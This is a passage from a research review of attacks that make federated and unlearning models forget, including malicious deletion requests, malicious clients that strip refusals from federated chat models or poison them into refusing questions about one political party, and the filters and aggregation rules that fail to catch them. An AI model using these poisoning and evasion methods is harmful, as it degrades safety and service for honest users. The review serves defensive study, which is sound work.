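The requests also affected samples similar to the target. With one unlearning method on CIFAR-10, the model gave the attacker's label to 85% of a group of 50 similar images. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as still impressive on randomly chosen groups, which suggests the damage spread well beyond the target. The main results don't include overall accuracy after the attack, so it is hard to tell how selective the forgetting was.

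Deletions can also disadvantage a group without being optimised. Zhao and colleagues randomly deleted up to half of the white defendants' records from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which white defendants were the minority. This widened the gap between the groups on two fairness measures. A group can therefore affect a model's fairness just by leaving in large numbers, though a wider gap isn't necessarily forgetting.

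### FedMUA and the removal of features

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FedMUA*, brought malicious requests to federated learning. Their example is a group of banks that train a credit-scoring model together. One bank wants the model to give a rival's customer a low rating, so it asks to remove certain features from its own records. The attack has three steps:

1. The malicious client estimates how much each of its training examples affects the prediction for the target. It uses an influence function, which approximates how the target's loss would change if training gave that example slightly more weight. It keeps examples that lower the target's loss and share a label with one another.
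2. It changes the features of those examples so that they resemble the target, within a limit on the size of the change.
3. It presents the change as a request to remove features, updates its local model accordingly and sends the result to the server.

Chen and colleagues explain that the altered examples end up close to the target but with a different label. If so, the attack works much like data poisoning, in that the model loses useful information about the target and also learns something false about it, while the deletion request disguises the attack.

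They tested FedEraser and KNOT, which groups clients into clusters to reduce retraining. The table gives the share of targets that the model misclassified, averaged over both methods and four aggregation rules. The non-IID split used α = 0.5. The last column shows the result on IID data with Chen and colleagues' proposed defence.

| Dataset | IID data | Non-IID data | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
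| Purchase (shopping records, two classes) | 91% | 70% | 35% |
| MNIST | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 84% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | not given | not given |
| Credit Score | 55% | not given | not given |

Ordinary unlearning caused few of these errors, at most 7.5% on average for any dataset in the table. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean offered almost no protection. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point on average, but this is expected when the attack targets one test sample at a time.

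Chen and colleagues' headline result is an 80% success rate with only 0.3% malicious requests. The 0.3% is a share of training samples. Two of the 10 or 20 clients were malicious, so the attacker controlled 10% or 20% of the federation. With one malicious client among 20, the success rate was above 60% on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on MNIST. It also fell markedly when they kept two attackers and added more honest clients.

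The attack also does not scale easily to a class. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous targets from one to nine, the success rate fell by about 45% on average, and a class in a test set such as CIFAR-10's has 1,000 images. FedMUA therefore shows that a deletion request can change a specific person's result, which may be serious for that person, but not that it can erase a class or a group.

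The proposed defence relies on malicious clients sending larger updates than honest ones in the early rounds. The server scales down updates whose size is above the upper quartile, multiplying them by 0.1 in the strongest version. This more than halved the attack's success rate on Purchase and MNIST, but the attack still worked on most CIFAR-10 targets. Adversarial training, one of two existing defences that Chen and colleagues tried, left the success rate at 65% on average.

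A cut-off at the upper quartile will catch about a quarter of updates even when nobody is attacking. The defence could therefore suppress the only client with a rare class, as the robust aggregation rules could. Chen and colleagues tested it only on IID data, where no client is the sole holder of a class, so their results don't show how much forgetting the defence itself might cause.

### Copying the model and asking to leave

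*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that begins during training. In the centralised version, the attacker adds copies of someone else's data to the training set and later asks for the copies to be deleted. If the server retrains without them, the model still learns the same data from the originals, so the attacker can accuse the owner of ignoring the request. If the server instead fine-tunes on the copies with random wrong labels, accuracy collapses, falling from 68.1% to 9.8% in one test on CIFAR-10.

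In the federated version, the malicious client copies the global model. It returns the weights it received in each round as if they were its own work. At the end it asks to leave, and the server has to unlearn a series of models that are nearly identical to the global one. The table shows test accuracy after the request:

| Dataset | Before | After retraining | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
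| MNIST | 98.2% | 97.8% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.8% | 58.8% | 10.0% |
| FaceScrub (photographs of faces) | 88.9% | 86.8% | 17.4% |

A server can easily recognise exact copies and refuse to unlearn them. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained a local model that behaves like the global one but has different weights. These near-copies got past the checks, and gradient ascent reduced accuracy on MNIST to 43.1%.

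This damage is untargeted, and it is unclear how much of it the copying caused. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, can ruin a model by itself, and the tables have no run where the server uses it after an honest client leaves, for comparison.

Ye and colleagues also discuss a targeted version but report no experiment on it. They expect little harm if an attacker copies one client's examples of a class and the server unlearns them, since other clients still supply the class. If the attacker copies the class across all clients and asks the server to remove it, they expect the model to lose the class entirely, for honest users too. The second prediction is true almost by definition, because the purpose of class unlearning is to remove the class. The copies would matter mainly if the server accepted them as proof that the attacker was entitled to make the request.

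### Can the server check a request?

Many of these attacks would be harder if servers verified that the requested data had been in the training set. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on a centralised image classifier without that check. The attacker starts with a few real training images and adjusts their pixels so that unlearning them does as much harm as possible. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, requests covering 10 to 100 images cut test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as little as 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

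A targeted version sharply reduced accuracy on whichever class Huang and colleagues chose, while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than 10 points. The model was fully trained beforehand, so the drop is real forgetting. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to erasing a single class through a deletion request. However, a loss of up to 10 points on other classes is still much more collateral damage than the best label-flipping attacks caused.

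Checking requests was difficult. Honest users may submit a recompressed copy of their picture, so the server has to tolerate small differences. Huang and colleagues tried six ways of measuring how far a submitted image differed from the original, including four kinds of image fingerprint. When the attacker limited the size of its changes, most of the checks did worse than chance, because the doctored images were closer to the originals than the honest recompressed copies were.

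A server that keeps the training data can avoid unlearning doctored images by finding the original nearest to each one and unlearning that instead. Even then, the choice of images affects how much unlearning harms the model. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten training images, and the most harmful set raised the error on the remaining training data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set.

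A federated server can't do this lookup because it never has the data. It could ask clients to submit fingerprints of their data in advance, but small changes to the data would probably defeat those too. Ownership is easier to establish when a client asks to remove its entire contribution, since a server that keeps individual updates can check who sent them. But the attacker in *Data Duplication* would pass that check, because it did send the updates it wants removed.

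Retraining from scratch stops the collapse that gradient ascent causes in *Data Duplication*, and would remove over-unlearning in general. But retraining doesn't help when a client legitimately owns data that the model needs. If one client holds all the data for a rare class, it can make the model forget that class by leaving, and the server can't prevent this without refusing a valid request.

### Retaliation against a client that leaves

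Honest deletion requests create another opening. Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, consider a client that resents the disruption caused by someone else's request. Their Discrimination-Unlearning Attack damages the model on the departed client's data. The attacker sees only what every client sees, including the global model before and after the deletion, and proceeds as follows:

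1. It generates artificial data and simulates federated training and unlearning on its own machine. From these simulations, it trains classifiers to tell whether a sample belonged to the deleted data, to the retained data or to neither.
2. It generates random samples, keeps those that the classifiers identify as deleted, and refines them by flipping individual features. The result is an approximation of the departed client's data.
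3. It rejoins normal training with the objective: loss on its own data − λ × loss on the reconstructed data.

The last step raises the loss on the target while trying to preserve everything else. Sheng and colleagues tested it on two tabular datasets, with full retraining and four faster unlearning methods:

| Dataset | Fall on the departed client's data | Fall on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
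| Location (places people visited, 30 classes) | 4.5 to 6.3 points | 1.3 to 1.8 points |
| Purchase100 (shopping records, 100 classes) | 5.3 to 12.7 points | 1.3 to 3.4 points |

In every case, accuracy fell at least twice as much on the departed client's data as on the test data. Before the attack, both were around 60%. The model no longer carried the client's influence but could still classify its data by generalising from other clients, and the attack weakened that ability. The effect is modest, and the before-and-after comparison comes from a single run, with no control in which the attacker trained honestly. Still, it is direct evidence from federated learning that an attacker can target one client's kind of data after the model has learned to handle it.

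Checking ownership would not stop this attack, because the deletion request is genuine. More thorough unlearning may help the attacker, since the attack's classifiers were most accurate after full retraining, at 71% on Location and 80% on Purchase100.

Sheng and colleagues designed the attack mainly for tabular data. Both tabular datasets consist of yes-or-no features, 446 in one and 600 in the other, which makes it practical to search for the deleted records by flipping one feature at a time. For images, they tested only the classifiers from the first step and assumed that the attacker had its own images for the simulations. The classifiers' accuracy was 63% to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 64% to 69% on SVHN, but reconstructing a usable photograph from such a signal is much harder.

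## Can a federated language model lose its safety training or its helpfulness on one topic?

Malicious clients can make a federated language model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This is some of the clearest evidence of forgetting in federated learning, because some experiments began with models that already refused such requests. Malicious clients can also teach a model to refuse questions about one topic, although it may still know the answers. There seems to be no published federated experiment in which an attacker removes a single skill, such as coding.

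### How clients train a shared language model

In federated instruction tuning, clients start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Each client trains it further on pairs of instructions and responses, and the server averages the results. For safety training, some pairs consist of a harmful request and a refusal.

Language models have billions of weights, so clients rarely train or send all of them. They usually freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two small matrices to a large one:

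new matrix = frozen matrix W + B × A

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. A client trains r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n, which is far fewer because the rank r is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The original model stays intact, but users get the model with the adapter, which is enough to change how it behaves.

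### Why a model can stop refusing

A model learns to refuse through training, so further training can weaken its refusals. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a "refusal feature", a vector in the model's internal activations that encodes rejection. If refusal depends on a single vector, a small change to the weights could plausibly switch it off.

Honest data can shift a model in the same direction as an attack. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that training a model to answer ordinary requests resembles training it to answer harmful ones, since both reward a direct, detailed reply. Clients whose data contain no refusals may therefore act like the bystanders in the earlier ten-client example.

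Evidence from models with a single trainer supports this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews studies in which fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data partly removed a model's safety training. One of those studies found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened it the most.

Federated training may make ordinary forgetting worse. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Adaptive Transformer Block Expansion in Federated Fine-Tuning*, Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise paraphrases and tested it on three other language tasks. They compared it with separate copies of the model, each fine-tuned on one of those tasks. With ten honest clients and very uneven data (α = 0.1), the paraphrase model's accuracy was 13% to 31% below that of the copies, compared with about 4.5% to 12%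 below after centralised training. Some of the gap may be skill that the paraphrase model never had.

A few safety examples in the training data can make a model much safer. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), honest clients fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The model scored 95 out of 100 for safety when safety examples made up 3% of each client's data, and 38.5 when there were none.

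### How many malicious clients does it take?

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, varied the share of malicious clients in a federation of ten. Each client had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. Honest clients trained on one of two collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The table shows how often the final model responded safely to a set of harmful requests, according to another language model that acted as judge:

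| Honest : malicious | Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | Qwen 2.5 7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen 2.5 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 75.8% | 53.9% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| 8 : 2 | 20.8% | 10.6% | 66.9% | 51.9% |
| 7 : 3 | 14.8% | 7.9% | 44.2% | 37.7% |
| 6 : 4 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 39.8% | 23.5% |
| 5 : 5 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 24.4% | 14.0% |

When 20% of clients were malicious, safety fell by 29 to 55 points, even though about 47% of rounds would contain no malicious client at that ratio. A second source of harmful data produced falls of 46 to 63 points. Scores on a standard test of helpfulness, which started between 2.7 and 5.4, rose or fell by less than half a point. A server that tested only helpfulness would therefore probably have missed the damage to safety.

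However, Tao and colleagues don't report how safe the models were before training, so this may be blocked learning instead of forgetting.

The same problem is clearer in the earlier experiments by Ye and colleagues, which used a version of Llama 2 without safety training. With only honest clients, the model learned to respond safely to 66% of harmful requests. With three malicious clients out of ten, that fell to 26%, or 11% when the attackers used machine-generated data. The attack also worked in federations of 50 and 100 clients with the same share of attackers. These results are strong evidence that a minority of clients can control how safe the final model is, but they aren't evidence of forgetting.

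### Chat models that lose refusals they already had

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) used federated learning to fine-tune four safety-trained chat models. Before this training, each model gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. With LoRA adapters and one or five malicious clients out of 15, the rate exceeded 70% by round 20 in most cases. With two other kinds of adapter, which train less than 0.01% of the weights, it typically reached 40% to 60%.

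The most detailed results are for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, with three malicious clients and 12 honest ones. The honest clients trained on medical exam questions, on mathematics, or half on each. ClippedClustering is a robust aggregation rule that limits the size of updates and groups similar ones.

| Honest clients' data | Aggregation | Harmful answers | Medical accuracy | Maths accuracy |
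|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 1.3% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Medical | Plain average | 83.5% | 64.5% | 71.1% |
| Medical | ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 63.7% | 79.5% |
| Maths | Plain average | 49.5% | 26.2% | 83.5% |
| Maths | ClippedClustering | 3.0% | 53.0% | 81.0% |
| Half and half | Plain average | 77.5% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| Half and half | ClippedClustering | 81.0% | 61.1% | 81.3% |

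The model had learned to refuse and then stopped refusing, while it got better at the honest clients' task. The malicious clients seem to have caused this loss, because the model kept refusing when the ClippedClustering rule blocked their influence and the honest medical training continued.

That protection disappeared when half of the honest clients trained on medicine and half on maths. Robust rules usually have this weakness on non-IID data. DnC also protected the model when all honest clients had medical data, but the rate of harmful answers was 85.5% when they all had maths data. The median rule failed in every setting.

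The loss can outlast the attack. In a separate run, three malicious clients took part only in the first few rounds, and the rate of harmful answers rose as high as 57% on one test and 65% on another. It then stayed about the same while nine honest clients kept training on medical data. These clients had no examples of what the model had lost, unlike the honest clients that restored recall on dogs in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments. The rate fell below 10% only when clients with safety data joined.

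### Filtering out malicious adapters

*Safe-FedLLM* also proposes a filter that recognises malicious clients by their adapters. Before federated training starts, the server trains a classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. It looks only at changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, joined into one long vector x and scaled to length 1, so that the direction of the change counts but its size doesn't:

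probability that the update is malicious = σ(a · x + c)

Here a and c come from training the classifier, and σ converts any number into a probability. The server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. If almost all of a round's clients look suspicious, the server skips the round.

Tao and colleagues tested three versions of the filter. The step-level version checks every step of a client's local training, and the client-level version checks only the finished update. In the shadow-level version, each client also trains a second adapter from a fixed starting point, purely for inspection. The table shows safety with 30% malicious clients and LMSYS-Chat as the honest data:

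| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| None (plain average) | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Best of seven existing defences | 20.6% | 67.1% |
| Step-level filter | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Client-level filter | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Shadow-level filter | 77.1% | 96.9% |

In tests on Llama, the shadow-level filter caught more than 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. The other two versions caught at least 97% but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 18% of honest updates, which again risks flagging the only holder of some kind of data.

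These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who compared clients' updates in round 100 and found no clusters that separated malicious clients from honest ones. But their comparison used overall similarity and no labels, whereas the filter learns from labelled examples which directions matter. Timing may also contribute to the difference. The step-level and client-level filters became less precise as training went on, so both stop reclassifying clients after round 20.

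The tests of the filter were not very difficult. Its training examples came from the same sources as the attacks, although Tao and colleagues removed overlapping samples. The filter also requires every client's adapter to start from the same random values used in the classifier's training, and a classifier built for one model may fail on another. In the shadow-level version, the client trains the second adapter itself, so a malicious client could presumably train it on harmless data. The experiments don't include such an attacker.

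### Honest clients with toxic data

A model can also lose its safety training when nobody is attacking it. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers clients whose private messages and chat logs happen to contain hate speech or dangerous instructions. The study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, using direct preference optimisation. In this method, each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

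When 40% of the training examples were harmful, the model complied with 30.8% of direct harmful requests, up from 10.8%. It also became less truthful, scoring 33.9% on a standard test, compared with 45.8% after training on harmless data alone. However, its compliance with a set of known jailbreak prompts fell slightly, from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a version of the model without safety training. This model complied with 62.8% of harmful requests before the experiment and 58.7% after. The toxic data didn't make it less safe, because it had refused few harmful requests to begin with.

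Their defence runs a small classifier on each client's device to find harmful requests. For each one, it marks a refusal as the preferred answer and the original harmful answer as the rejected one. This limited compliance with harmful requests to 14.0%. When the clients only deleted the flagged examples, compliance still rose to 25.6%, so about three quarters of the damage remained. The classifier may have missed many toxic examples, or the ordinary fine-tuning may have weakened refusal by itself.

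A drop in safety therefore doesn't prove to the server that any client is malicious. How often honest clients would cause such a drop is harder to judge from this experiment, because the harmful share was high and Zhu and colleagues made some of the toxic data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, which is a form of label flipping. Attackers who controlled a fifth of the clients did more damage in the study by Li and colleagues, but the models and training methods differed too much to attribute this to intent.

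The two situations call for different defences. Excluding a client because of its adapter also discards its useful data, which is a loss if the client is honest. Using a classifier to clean the data on the device keeps the useful data, but a malicious client can switch the classifier off.

### Teaching the model to refuse one topic

An attacker can also exploit safety training to make a model refuse too much. Al Mamun and colleagues had malicious clients teach a shared model to refuse harmless questions about the US Democratic Party or men, or questions from gamers or lawyers. Ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 30 rounds. Under model poisoning, the malicious clients changed both their data and the training objective to put more weight on the chosen topic.

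| Malicious clients | Method | Refusals on the target | Refusals on other topics | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.23 | 95 |
| One of ten, average of four targets | Data poisoning | 59% | under 10% | not given | not given |
| One of ten, average of four targets | Model poisoning | 66% | under 10% | not given | not given |
| Two of ten, Democratic Party | Data poisoning | 95% | 13% | 4.20 | 92.5 |
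| Two of ten, Democratic Party | Model poisoning | 98% | 2% | 4.18 | 90 |

A single malicious client was enough to make the model refuse most questions about the target. Model poisoning largely confined the refusals to the target, whereas data poisoning with two clients also caused a noticeable number of refusals on other questions. The paper also reports shares of malicious clients as low as 1%, but these would require more than the ten clients it describes.

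Under four defences, including Multi-Krum, the model still refused 91% to 97% of prompts about the Democratic Party. The malicious updates were hard to spot because they were closer to the previous global model than the honest updates were. A rule that rejects outliers would therefore be more likely to reject an honest client than a malicious one.

Al Mamun and colleagues explain this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's distribution of answers has moved. If the model refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants to raise this to α, the smallest possible move is

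α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Suppose the attacker wants the model to give a chosen kind of answer with probability 0.9. If that answer is a refusal and the model already refuses 5% of the time, the move is about 2.4. If it is a new kind of answer that the model gives once in 10,000 times, the move is about 8.0, plus an extra amount if the attacker also changes how likely answers of that kind are relative to each other. Refusal is the smaller change because a safety-trained model already produces refusals.

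The argument depends on refusal being the more likely response at the start. The paper also states that refusal needs the smaller move whenever the extra amount is positive, but this doesn't follow if the model rarely refuses and already gives the other answer fairly often.

### Why a refusal may not be forgetting

A model that refuses to discuss a political party may still retain everything it learned about that party. Users lose the service either way, which could amount to censorship or discrimination. The experiments measured refusals and didn't test whether the knowledge was still there. Al Mamun and colleagues examined a poisoned model's activations and found that questions about the Democratic Party strongly activated a refusal direction, while other questions activated it much less. This suggests that the model suppressed its answers, though it doesn't rule out some loss of knowledge.

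The federated attack also ran while the model was still learning to follow instructions, so the experiment couldn't measure whether a model that first answered questions about the party helpfully later stopped. Showing forgetting would require that measurement and a way to test the model's knowledge of the party without triggering a refusal.

In an experiment with a single learner, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples about cricket reduced the refusal rate from around 90% to between 19% and 27%, depending on the target, so the refusals were less permanent than the title *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* suggests.

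### Can a federated model lose a single skill?

There seems to be no published federated study of an attack on a single skill, such as coding, medical advice or one language, though relevant work on languages may exist under another name. The closest evidence is a run in which Phi-3.5-Mini's medical accuracy fell from 56.9% to 26.2% when the honest clients trained on maths. The malicious clients were trying to remove refusals, so any effect they had on medical accuracy was unintended.

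They may still have caused much of the loss. Under ClippedClustering, which largely blocked the attack, medical accuracy fell by only 3.9 points instead of 30.7, and the model still got slightly better at maths. Similarly, when the honest clients trained on medicine, maths accuracy fell by 8.9 points under plain averaging but by less than a point under the two rules that blocked the attack. However, these rules could also have reduced forgetting by restraining honest updates, and Li and colleagues don't report the same accuracy figures for a run without malicious clients.

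The fall in medical accuracy may also overstate how much the model forgot. The test is multiple choice, and 26.2% is about what guessing would give with four options. The evaluation extracts an answer from the model's text, so a model that has learned to write out maths solutions could lose marks because of how it formats its answers.

Results from single learners suggest that skills don't all interfere with one another. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on maths lowered a model's average score on general tests from 66.9 to 64.2, while fine-tuning on code raised it from 68.9 to 71.5. *Train in Vain* (2026) reports another case of blocked learning, in which poisoned code examples kept models close to their original coding ability when clean examples would have improved it.

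A successful attack on one skill could be hard to notice. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of a single learner's data to change its behaviour on one task, and tested 12 models on three general benchmarks. Scores changed by 1.0 point on average and by at most 3.4, and they rose nearly as often as they fell.

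## Which behaviours are most exposed?

The most exposed behaviours are those that few or no honest clients still teach. An attacker needs little influence to remove such a behaviour, and honest training restores it slowly. A behaviour can also be at greater risk if it is rare in the data, is not practised, overlaps with other behaviours or is not tested. Researchers have measured some of these effects under attack and others only in ordinary forgetting, and some are still inferences.

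### Few clients teach it

As in the earlier ten-client example, a malicious client competes mainly with the clients that teach the behaviour, not with the whole federation. Attack experiments support this. Blocking five clients lowered a text classifier's score on one category by 70 points, and relabelling circle sketches worked only when malicious clients held most of the circles.

Attacks on fairness between groups point the same way. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, a malicious client minimises

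ordinary loss − λ × gap between groups

so it learns the task while making the model less fair. One version of the gap, called equalised odds, takes people with the same true label and compares how often the model gives a favourable prediction to each of two groups. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and the maximum is 1. The table shows results under plain averaging:

| Division of data among clients | Malicious clients | Accuracy | Gap |
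|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 70.8% | 0.298 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 72.4% | 0.369 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 71.3% | 0.430 |
| By the sensitive attribute | 0 | 72.3% | 0.224 |
| By the sensitive attribute | 1 | 59.6% | 0.577 |
| By the sensitive attribute | 2 | 50.3% | 0.997 |

The attack did far more damage when the data was divided among clients by the sensitive attribute, which presumably left fewer clients with data on each group. At a gap of 0.997, the model makes opposite predictions for nearly all people with the same true label depending on their group, so it must be wrong about nearly everyone with that label in one group. These figures don't show whether the model classified those people correctly before the attack.

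Even a behaviour that many honest clients train on is exposed if the server doesn't limit the size of updates. In *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, when the single malicious client attacked after 80 clean rounds, accuracy on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes ended below 1%, compared with 86% to 91% in clean runs. The other 29 clients were honest, all held those classes and took part in every round. However, to shift the average of 30 equal clients by a given amount, the attacker must deviate from the honest updates by 30 times that amount. A limit on update size should therefore weaken the attack, and behaviours that more honest clients train on would then be better protected.

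### It is rare in the data

Honest participants seldom have rare examples in their data, so their updates do little to correct what an attacker teaches the model about them. *RoFL* (2021), a study of secure federated learning, tested this by planting backdoors in a single round. A backdoor for typical inputs almost disappeared within a few rounds, but one for unusual inputs lasted at least 200 rounds in one task. If the model had handled those unusual inputs correctly before the attack, it would have lost that behaviour for as long as the backdoor lasted.

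*A Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on Long-Tailed Data* (2023) tested a class that was rare and held by few participants. Only one participant in ten had any examples of the digit 0, with a tenth of the usual amount of data, and a malicious participant flipped the labels on its own zeros. The model learned the digit better with the paper's proposed aggregation rule than with plain averaging or Multi-Krum. But the test measured how well the model learned a rare class, not whether it forgot one, and both the rarity and the attack made learning harder.

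Most of the evidence on group size comes from single learners. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, added mislabelled examples of one group to the training data. They chose groups either by annotations, such as race and age, or by clustering examples that a neural network represents in similar ways. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, instead flipped labels within annotated groups. The table shows two results from each study, with those of Jagielski and colleagues first:

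| Group | Group size | Wrong labels | Fall in the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of face photographs | 29 | 29 | 50 points |
| Cluster of CIFAR-10 images | about 126 | 126 | 74 points |
| Non-toxic comments annotated "Buddhist" | 314 | about 209 | 48 points |
| A larger group of comments | 5,541 | about 3,694 | 79 points |

Per wrong label, the model lost roughly ten times as much accuracy on the smaller group of comments as on the larger one, which fits the idea that rare behaviours are more exposed. The total loss was greater on the larger group, but Gupta and colleagues flipped two thirds of the labels in both, so the attacker had to corrupt far more data in the larger one.

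Groups can also be too small to attack this way. The smallest groups in two datasets lost only 4 and 9 points on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't generalise the wrong labels across such a group. The threshold seems to depend on the model, because a very small version of the language model BERT lost 2 points on the group of 314 comments, while a medium-sized version lost 82. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in census data differ widely in vulnerability. According to Gupta and colleagues, that study found no correlation between vulnerability and group size, but it covered only linear models.

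Some of the affected groups were demographic. Jagielski and colleagues reduced accuracy at predicting income from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women who were high school graduates. Accuracy at classifying gender from photographs fell from 100% to 60% for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, and by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The older group is probably small, so its 40-point drop may reflect only a few test images.

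Both studies trained models on clean and poisoned data together and compared them with models trained on clean data alone. The drops therefore measure learning that the attack prevented, not forgetting, but they are still useful evidence of how much poison it takes to single out a group.

### Nobody practises it any more

Once clients stop training on a behaviour, they no longer reinforce it when other updates weaken it. *No One Left Behind* (Dong, Li et al., 2023) gives the example of hospitals that share a diagnostic model. When COVID-19 arrives, the hospitals train on the new disease, and new clinics join that have data on COVID-19 but none on older diseases. The model then gets worse at diagnosing the older diseases. The paper also distinguishes easy-to-forget classes from hard-to-forget ones, and uses a training loss designed to even out how quickly the model forgets them.

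Newer experiments confirm that forgetting is severe even without attackers. In *Exemplar-condensed Federated Class-incremental Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved 90% of existing clients to new classes at each stage and added new clients. On CIFAR-100, split into ten stages, their method averaged 49.17% accuracy but finished at 27.97%, even though clients kept condensed examples of old classes. Part of that difference arises because the model has more classes to tell apart at the end.

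*Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small federation learned to classify brain recordings one class at a time. Even with distillation, a standard remedy for forgetting, final accuracy was 20.0%, the score a model would get by recognising only the newest of five classes. In *FedGTEA* (2025), by contrast, average forgetting under the paper's own method was between 4.5% and 8.6%, depending on the task sequence, and other methods typically reached 9% to 14% on the hardest sequence.

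Averages like these can hide large differences between classes. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, studied a single learner that replayed an equal share of stored examples from every old class. They measured forgetting for each class as

(accuracy when first learned − accuracy now) / accuracy when first learned

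In 12% of the training stages, the model forgot one class heavily while its accuracy on another rose slightly above what it was when the model first learned that class. Federated clients may add to this imbalance, because each chooses its stored examples without knowing what the others keep. Qi, Meng and Yu (2025), in *Balancing the Past and Present*, had clients coordinate their choices and gave old examples more weight in training. They report accuracy gains of 2% to 15% over six other methods.

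There is less evidence about forgetting under attack. In *SacFL*, a poisoned task damaged earlier tasks more than a later honest task did. Chat models that lost their refusals didn't recover them while honest clients trained only on medical data, which suggests that an attack's effects can last when honest clients don't train the lost behaviour.

### It shares features with another behaviour

Similarity affects ordinary forgetting and targeted poisoning differently. In ordinary training, learning a new class can disturb features that an old class also uses, so we might expect the model to forget the most similar old classes most. Tamajo and colleagues measured similarity as the average score the model gave an old class on images of the new classes, before it was trained on them. This score correlated moderately with forgetting at the second stage of training, but at the third stage the rank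 correlation averaged only 0.25 on a benchmark of small photographs.

How well the stored examples represented a class was a much better predictor of forgetting. The model forgot a class more when the last-layer gradients from its stored examples and from its full original data differed more. A federation could have a similar problem if the clients that still teach a class have unrepresentative examples of it, though this is an inference from a single learner.

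Attackers can do more damage to groups that the model already represents separately. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 images by their raw pixels, the five most vulnerable clusters lost 18.7 points on average. When they clustered the images by the network's last layer instead, the average loss was 32.7 points. Gupta and colleagues found a similar difference between datasets. A group that made up 3% of the training data lost up to 80 points when its defining traits were recorded directly in the data, as in census records, but only around 25 points when the model had to infer them from photographs.

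Meerza and Liu try to exploit this separation in a federation. Their attack works as follows:

1. The malicious client trains normally on its own data.
2. It estimates how each example from the favoured group affects accuracy for the target group, and keeps the examples that lower it.
3. It finds neurons that contribute little to predictions for the favoured group, and trains only those on the examples it kept.

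If the two groups rely on the same neurons, the third step leaves little room for an attack. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* tested this method on census data with one malicious client. Under plain averaging, the equalised-odds gap was 0.297 with the attack and 0.298 without it. The paper was testing the method as a rival to its own, but the result suggests that the attack doesn't work everywhere.

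Tolpegin and colleagues found on both of their image datasets that an attacker can't rely on picking the classes the model already confuses. Shared features matter under attack, but similarity alone is a poor guide to which class an attack will harm, because other classes can also affect the boundary between two similar ones. *Partner in Crime* (2024) describes an attack that also mislabels some of these intermediate classes to strengthen its effect on the intended class.

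### Nobody tests it

Testing doesn't affect how easily a model forgets a behaviour, but without it the loss can last much longer. Overall accuracy can be misleading. In the fairness attack in the earlier table, with one malicious client and the ordinary division of data, accuracy rose by 1.6 points while the gap between groups grew.

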